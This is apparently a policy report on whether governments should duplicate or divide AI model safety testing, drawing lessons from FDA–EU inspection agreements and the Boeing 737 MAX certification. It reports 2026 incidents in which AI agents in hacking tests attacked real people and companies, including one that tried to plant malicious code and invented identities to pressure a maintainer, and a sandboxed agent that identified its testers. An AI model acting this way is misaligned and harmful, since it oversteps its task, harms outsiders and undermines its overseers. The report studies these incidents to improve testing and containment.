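By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European inspectors had also done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 for the Europeans. Abdoo, an FDA official, wrote that the agency wanted to spend the time it saved on riskier factories. He gave no figure for the money saved and acknowledged that regulators needed better data on the agreement's effects. The US National Academies had recently reviewed similar agreements around the world and found surprisingly little evidence of how well they worked.

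The FDA and the EU have been satisfied enough with their mutual recognition agreement to extend it. The FDA now recognises the human-medicine inspectorates of all 27 EU countries and the veterinary inspectorates of 18, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (GaBI Online, 2026) reports that European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States since October 2025.

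The agreement covers facts about factories, and each side still decides for itself whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. This division is sensible because two trained inspectors with similar written standards should usually report the same things about a factory, while two competent agencies can interpret the same trial differently, as they did with ataluren and aducanumab.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

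Aviation regulators rely on each other more than medical regulators do. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft, and other authorities usually accept most of that work when they issue their own approvals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Regulators around the world then approved the aircraft, but most of them relied on the FAA's examination.

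The FAA had in turn left much of the examination to Boeing. US law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and most aviation authorities do something similar. This arrangement failed to catch two serious faults in MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on only one sensor at a time, and it could keep repeating the command. The FAA (2021) later put these two faults at the top of its list of problems to fix.

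A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA responded by ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying worldwide. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two accidents to 346.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore followed on 12 March. The FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada. The foreign authorities were willing to act on less evidence than the FAA, though they had no better technical explanation of the crashes. This willingness can be as useful as better detection when the danger is large and a false alarm only costs money. But none of the major foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft after the first crash, when doing so might have saved the passengers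 on the second.

The FAA then invited other authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the European Union. The FAA's members had not worked on the original certification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) sets out the panel's findings.

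The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had designed the software for tight turns at high speed, then changed it to work at low speed and made it much more forceful without updating all the safety documents. At one point a description of MCAS disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA group responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the software either. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and Boeing employees making decisions on the FAA's behalf reportedly faced "undue pressures". AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described Boeing as effectively auditing its own design.

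More foreign scrutiny in 2017 might not have caught the problem. The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the rules for such updates let regulators focus on the parts that had changed. The panel found that the FAA had followed these rules, but that the rules did not adequately cover how several changes might combine. Other countries used a harmonised version of the same approach, so a European engineer who repeated the FAA's work might also have missed the danger.

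The panel itself could not judge whether airlines could maintain the aircraft properly, because none of its members had the right expertise. Ten aviation authorities had sent people, but apparently nobody had checked that the team covered every subject. Under the panel's terms, however, members could submit recommendations that their colleagues did not support. The joint US-UK reports on AI models, which both institutes must approve, have no such provision.

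The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refused to rely on the FAA's assessment again and reviewed the redesigned 737 MAX itself. It examined flight controls beyond MCAS and had its own pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some extra conditions. EASA allowed crews to switch off the control column's shaking during a false stall warning, because it could distract them in an emergency. It also temporarily barred airlines from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing agreed to develop a further safeguard against faulty sensor readings.

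The changes were modest, and EASA accepted the FAA's main repairs. But by then the FAA had spent 20 months examining the aircraft under intense public scrutiny and was much less likely to have missed a major problem. If EASA had reviewed the aircraft as thoroughly in 2017, it would have had far more to find.

Dozens of approvals of the 737 MAX relied on one American review and offered little more protection than the review itself. Counting approvals can therefore be misleading, because a country adds a second check only if its own staff examine the product. The case also suggests that a second check is most valuable when the first regulator is close to the manufacturer. The FAA was short of staff and depended on Boeing's employees, and the FDA's review of aducanumab drew similar criticism. CAISI does not let AI companies certify their own models on its behalf, but it has a small budget and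 needs their cooperation, so a second institute that runs its own tests could be useful for the same reason.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug and aviation regulators can refuse approval. When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, Merrell had to prove that the drug was safe, so she could block it without proving that it was dangerous. Many of the best catches by second regulators in medicine were likewise refusals for lack of evidence. The British and American AI institutes, by contrast, have to find a flaw and persuade the developer that it matters. Only the European Commission has legal powers over AI models that come close to those of drug and aviation regulators.

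A national ban also gives a country less protection from an AI model than from a drug or an aircraft. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide protected Americans while Germans were taking it, and China could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace without anyone's agreement. A government that kept an AI model off its own market would still be exposed to hackers who used it from abroad. But when one AI institute finds a flaw, everyone can benefit if the developer fixes it. When OpenAI fixed the hole that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, British users benefited as much as American ones, whereas the FDA's doubts about ataluren helped nobody in Europe for years.

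Kelsey's delay worked partly because the drug was already in use in another country. Developers usually release an AI model in many countries at once, so a cautious government has little chance to see its effects elsewhere before its own citizens are exposed.

Evidence is also much more standardised in medicine than in AI testing. Companies test drugs in clinical trials that follow international guidelines, and regulators in different countries mostly read the same results. AI institutes each run their own tests, so a disagreement between them may only reflect different methods, as it did in some of the joint exercises. But the lack of standards also makes a second AI institute more likely to find something new. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI institutes duplicate each other's work.

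Drugs also stay the same for decades, so regulators can correct a bad decision years later, as Europe did with ataluren. A developer may replace an AI model within months and change its safeguards even more often. A second review that took as long as EASA's would cover a model that few people still used. Aircraft can change during review too. Boeing made the MCAS software dangerous through changes partway through certification, and the FAA's specialists were left judging a milder version than the one that flew. An AI institute that tests an early version of a model runs the same risk.

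## What does a second government's testing cost, and how could the work be divided?

National institutes have few specialists and often test the same AI models, so a second test of one model takes up staff who could be testing another. American and European drug regulators have a similar problem, and they accept each other's factory inspections partly so that inspectors can check other plants. A second test also takes up the developer's time, and a British test in July 2026 showed that testing can put outsiders at risk.

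### Money and specialists

Institutes do not seem to publish what they spend on testing a single model, but British figures give a rough upper limit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, states that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If the institute had spent its entire current budget of £66 million a year on this testing for two years, each model would have cost £4.4 million. The real cost is probably far lower, because the budget also pays for research and software. At £4.4 million per model, CAISI's $10 million a year would not cover two tests, yet it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

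Skilled people may be harder to find than money. UK AISI pays its technical staff less than companies would, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. More governments now want the same kinds of specialist. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), and Australia was still setting up its institute in May. If a new institute hires its hackers and biologists from an existing one, the total number of testers stays the same.

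Computing costs are rising too. Recent models show their full hacking ability only when testers give them a lot of computing power, and a second government that repeats the test must pay for that computing power again. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. It makes each government's tests cheaper, but both governments still pay to run the same test.

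### What developers give up, and what they say they gain

Developers also have to assign staff to a government's tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes custom configurations that the company built for the British testers and adjusted as results came in, in addition to the weekly meetings. Anthropic was in daily contact with the two institutes during critical phases. Neither company has said how many hours its staff spent. For comparison, OpenAI's wider testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, or about two and a half years of work for one person.

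Testing by a second government probably takes a developer less work than testing by the first. Once the developer has built a version of its model without filters, it can share that version with another institute. But its engineers still have to answer the new team's questions, read the team's reports and work out which of the reported flaws they already know about.

Some developers have objected to dealing with several governments. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

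OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked closely with both institutes, are more positive. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss, and that continuing work can be more valuable than a single test before release. Anthropic encouraged other companies to take part. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists three main purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's own results, applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity.

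These statements are partly publicity, so the companies' actions are better evidence. Both companies could have stopped cooperating with the British but continued, apart from the interruption that followed the White House's request. This suggests they think the benefits outweigh the staff time, though the benefits may include goodwill from governments that could regulate them or buy their products.

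Delay could be a bigger problem for a developer than staff time. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute said that it often has only a short time with a model before release, which is partly why it invested early in automated tests. Two institutes that work at the same time need not delay a release. If one has to wait for the other, as the White House wanted in September 2026, two three-week tests take six weeks. The developer then has to postpone the release or go ahead without the second set of results.

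### More places where a model can leak

Security seems to worry developers more than repetition does. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and report that developers restrict outside access because of security concerns. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by outsiders
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
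- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Google supported the project, which did not cover government regulators. But a stolen government password is as useful to a thief as a stolen company password.

The security risk depends on what the tester receives. A model's weights cannot be stolen or leaked from a tester who can only send prompts to the developer's computers. A tester with the weights, training data and design documents can judge the model most accurately, but a breach would also expose the most. A second government may need this deeper access to find what the first one missed, so its most useful tests may also carry the most security risk.

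Fortune (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online chat had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. No government tester was involved, but the case shows how authorising another group of people can help outsiders gain access.

An institute can also leak information about itself to the model it is testing. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, despite the testers' initial countermeasures. It also worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

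Each new testing site adds about as much risk of a leak as the one before it but finds fewer new dangers. Suppose each site independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak every year. With ten sites, the number of members in the International Network, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.6%. If independent testers each miss 30 of a model's 100 dangers, the first finds 70, the second adds 21, the third about 6 and the fourth about 2.

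### When the test itself attacks people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a routine hacking test. The institute had told AI agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but some of them had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The investigation found no resulting harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

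The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The testers contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, because the institute had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran.

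AISI contributed to this by leaving the agents connected to the internet and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem unsolvable by the intended route. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring during tests, and changed its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could then resume most of its testing. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. For about two months, the accident took up specialists' time and left Britain without some of its most demanding tests.

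Developers and their contractors had similar accidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. It blamed a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* explains that in one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched a fictional target's. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks. On 29 July, OpenAI learned of an incident during Irregular's tests of its models.

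The British accident is therefore a reason to count accidents among the drawbacks of any extra test, not a sign that governments are unusually careless. The risk grows with the number of dangerous runs and the number of separate setups that someone can misconfigure. A second government that repeats every hacking test roughly doubles both. If two governments split the same set of tests, the number of runs stays the same.

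Before the incident, the testers had never seen agents target real people in this way. They could have learned of this behavior without using the open internet, because Mythos 5 also attacked when researchers later reran the incident in a simulation.

### Can an extra guard make a site less safe?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security in three ways. A new guard may be a thief's accomplice. Guards may become less alert because each expects the others to notice an intruder. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sagan warned against assuming that more guards help, though he did not conclude that they always make security worse.

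The July accident resembles the problem of the dishonest guard, because UK AISI's job is to find dangers and its testing created one. Nobody at the institute meant any harm, but the open-source project would have been safer that week without the tests.

Modest evidence also suggests that one safeguard can make people relax another. UK AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. In this case the testers were relying on the developers. It is harder to tell whether institutes rely too much on each other. The only public government tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards were British, which could mean that CAISI sensibly left the job to its partner or that it assumed someone else was doing it.

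No public evidence shows a developer testing less because governments also test. In 2025, OpenAI ran long campaigns to test its safeguards while UK AISI was attacking them too. But that is one company in one year, and it wouldn't reveal a subtler change, such as managers approving a risky release more readily because two governments have tested the model. A better check would compare how much internal testing companies do on models that governments also test with how much they do on other models.

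### When does a second test pay for itself?

A second test pays when

d × a × L > C

Here d is the chance that the second test finds a serious flaw the first test missed, and a is the chance that someone acts on the finding. L is the loss this action prevents. C is the full cost of the second test, including the developer's time, any delay, and the expected damage from leaks and accidents.

The numbers in this example are invented. The institute spends $1 million and the developer spends $0.5 million. Delay costs another $1 million, and the risk of leaks and accidents adds $0.5 million, so the total cost, C, is $3 million. The second test has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw that the first one missed. If it finds one, there is a 50% chance that the developer fixes it, and the fix would prevent $200 million of damage. The expected benefit is therefore $5 million, which is more than C,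 so the test is worth doing.

| Invented case | d | a | L | Expected benefit | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 50% | $200 million | $5 million | Yes |
| The two testers tend to miss the same flaws | 2.5% | 50% | $200 million | $2.5 million | No |
| The developer rarely acts | 5% | 20% | $200 million | $2 million | No |
| A rare flaw could cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 50% | $10 billion | $5 million | Yes |

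The starting example becomes a bad investment if the correlation between the testers' misses is 0.5, or if the developer ignores most findings. If the possible loss is enormous, however, even a test with a tiny chance of success can be worthwhile.

The rule is easy to abuse because nobody knows L for the worst dangers, so a supporter can justify almost any test by choosing a large enough number. L should also be limited to the harm that the test prevents. If users would have reported the flaw a month later anyway, the test prevents only a month of harm.

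Passing the rule isn't enough to justify funding a second government's testing either, because the same $3 million might do more good elsewhere. If CAISI could use it to hire people who would find twice as many new flaws as the second government would, the money should go to CAISI. The second government has a stronger case for the money when it offers something CAISI can't buy, such as freedom from American political pressure.

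The costs and benefits also fall on different countries. Suppose Britain pays the institute's $1 million in the starting example and would suffer a tenth of the damage. Britain's expected benefit is $0.5 million, so it loses money on the test even though the world as a whole gains. Governments that consider only their own interests will pay for too few second tests, and each will be tempted to wait for another to do them. Sharing the cost or dividing the tests can reduce this problem.

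### Four ways to share the work

Two institutes could both test every subject, divide the subjects between them, divide the subjects but repeat a small part of each other's work, or have one accept the other's results. The table compares these arrangements for a model with 100 dangers, assuming that each institute misses 30% of the dangers it looks for. A cost of 1 is what one institute would spend to test every subject. In the third arrangement, the institutes repeat a fifth of the work.

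| Arrangement | Cost | Dangers found if misses are independent | Dangers found at a correlation of 0.5 | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition | 2 | 91 | 80.5 | On everything |
| Division by subject | 1 | 70 | 70 | None |
| Division with a fifth repeated | 1.2 | 74.2 | 72.1 | On the repeated part |
| Accepting another's results | Slightly over 1 | 70 | 70 | None |

Repeating every test finds the most problems, but it also costs the most, burdens the developer twice and doubles the number of dangerous test runs. It makes sense when a model might be far more dangerous than earlier ones, or when the governments have reasons to distrust each other.

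In the table, dividing the work by subject looks no better than using a single institute, but that holds only if one institute can afford to test everything. If each can afford only half the subjects, one alone finds 35 dangers and the two together find 70. This is closer to the real position of CAISI and UK AISI, which divided their 2025 tests of OpenAI's products roughly this way. The weakness is that each subject depends on a single tester, so some dangers will have no government tester if a government narrows its institute's mandate or Washington cuts off British access again.

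Repeating a fifth of the work finds about 4 more dangers for a fifth of the cost of full repetition, which is the same return on the money. Partial repetition does better if the institutes choose the most important tests to repeat, such as those for biological weapons or any whose result might decide whether a developer releases the model. They should pick some of the repeated tests at random and keep the choice secret until both have finished, or each might take more care over the work it expected its partner to check. The repeated tests would also show how often both institutes miss the same dangers, and so whether more repetition would be worthwhile.

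An institute that accepts another's results finds nothing new, but its staff are free to do other work. This suits a small institute that could never test every model itself and might do more good by testing models in languages, or for kinds of fraud, that larger institutes neglect. But trust takes time to build. The FDA took about five years to satisfy itself that Europe's inspectorates were reliable, and factory inspections are much more standardised than AI tests.

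An institute can more safely rely on a partner's report of a flaw than on a report that the partner found none. If UK AISI reports a jailbreak, CAISI can test it, but if UK AISI reports finding none, CAISI has to trust that it 
searched hard enough. A government could reasonably accept every flaw that a partner can demonstrate and still run its own search on models that the partner has cleared.

Governments could also divide the work by model instead of by subject, but they tend to want to test the same models. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available, and any other institute that follows this rule will choose mostly the same ones.

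### Shared tools save time and spread mistakes

Each of these arrangements is cheaper if the institutes use the same tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect, the British testing software, to become the industry standard. But sharing tools also makes the institutes more likely to miss the same problems.

Two invented examples show when sharing is worth it. In both, shared tools raise the correlation between the testers' misses from 0.2 to 0.4.

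| Invented case | Each institute's miss rate | Dangers both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong institutes, separate tools | 0.30 | 13.2 |
| Two strong institutes, shared tools | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| Two weak institutes, separate tools | 0.60 | 40.8 |
| Two weak institutes, shared tools | 0.40 | 25.6 |

The strong institutes each improve, but together they miss slightly more than before. The weak ones gain so much skill that the extra correlation hardly matters. This supports giving good tools to new institutes, such as Australia's and Germany's, while CAISI and UK AISI keep some of their tests separate.

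The accidents of 2026 showed how a shared test environment can spread a fault. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that, after the problem with OpenAI's models, Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers that came from the same environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems to controls on internet access. The models mainly mistook the real world for a simulation. Irregular also defends some internet access as necessary, because real attackers use it and a test without it can be unrealistic.

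Sharing an environment also helps because a repair to it protects everyone who uses it. Institutes could share the parts that record results and keep agents contained, as long as several of them check the containment. Each institute could then write its own tasks and scoring rules, which would make them less likely to overlook the same danger in a model, though a fault in the shared parts would still affect all of them.

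### What governments have agreed so far

In the published agreements of 2026, governments promise to cooperate but don't divide the tests among themselves. Britain and Australia signed theirs on 25 May. It covers joint research, possible staff exchanges and sharing information about AI capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government (2026) adds that the two countries will support the International Network's work. Neither account describes assigning a subject or a model to either institute, or a commitment by either country to accept the other's results.

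The British-German statement, published in June, is similar. The two governments will share good practice in testing, exchange expertise and "align research priorities", according to the German-British Chamber of Industry and Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The statement also recognises the powers that EU law gives the AI Office, so Germany may have to agree any division of labour with Brussels as well as London. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, Britain and Japan make a comparable promise to develop the science of testing through the Network.

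Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closer to proposing a division of labour. They argue that UK AISI should concentrate on work where it adds something unique, and suggest that it develop ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and support British companies that test AI. This would make the institute more specialised, but they do not say which tests other governments should take over.

UK AISI published a plan in October to develop common technical practices with companies and other governments, which it hopes could later inform formal standards. Common standards would make it easier for one institute to accept another's results, because each would know what the other had done. But neither common standards nor aligned research priorities would settle which institute runs which tests, and aligned priorities could increase duplication if they lead two institutes to choose the same tests.
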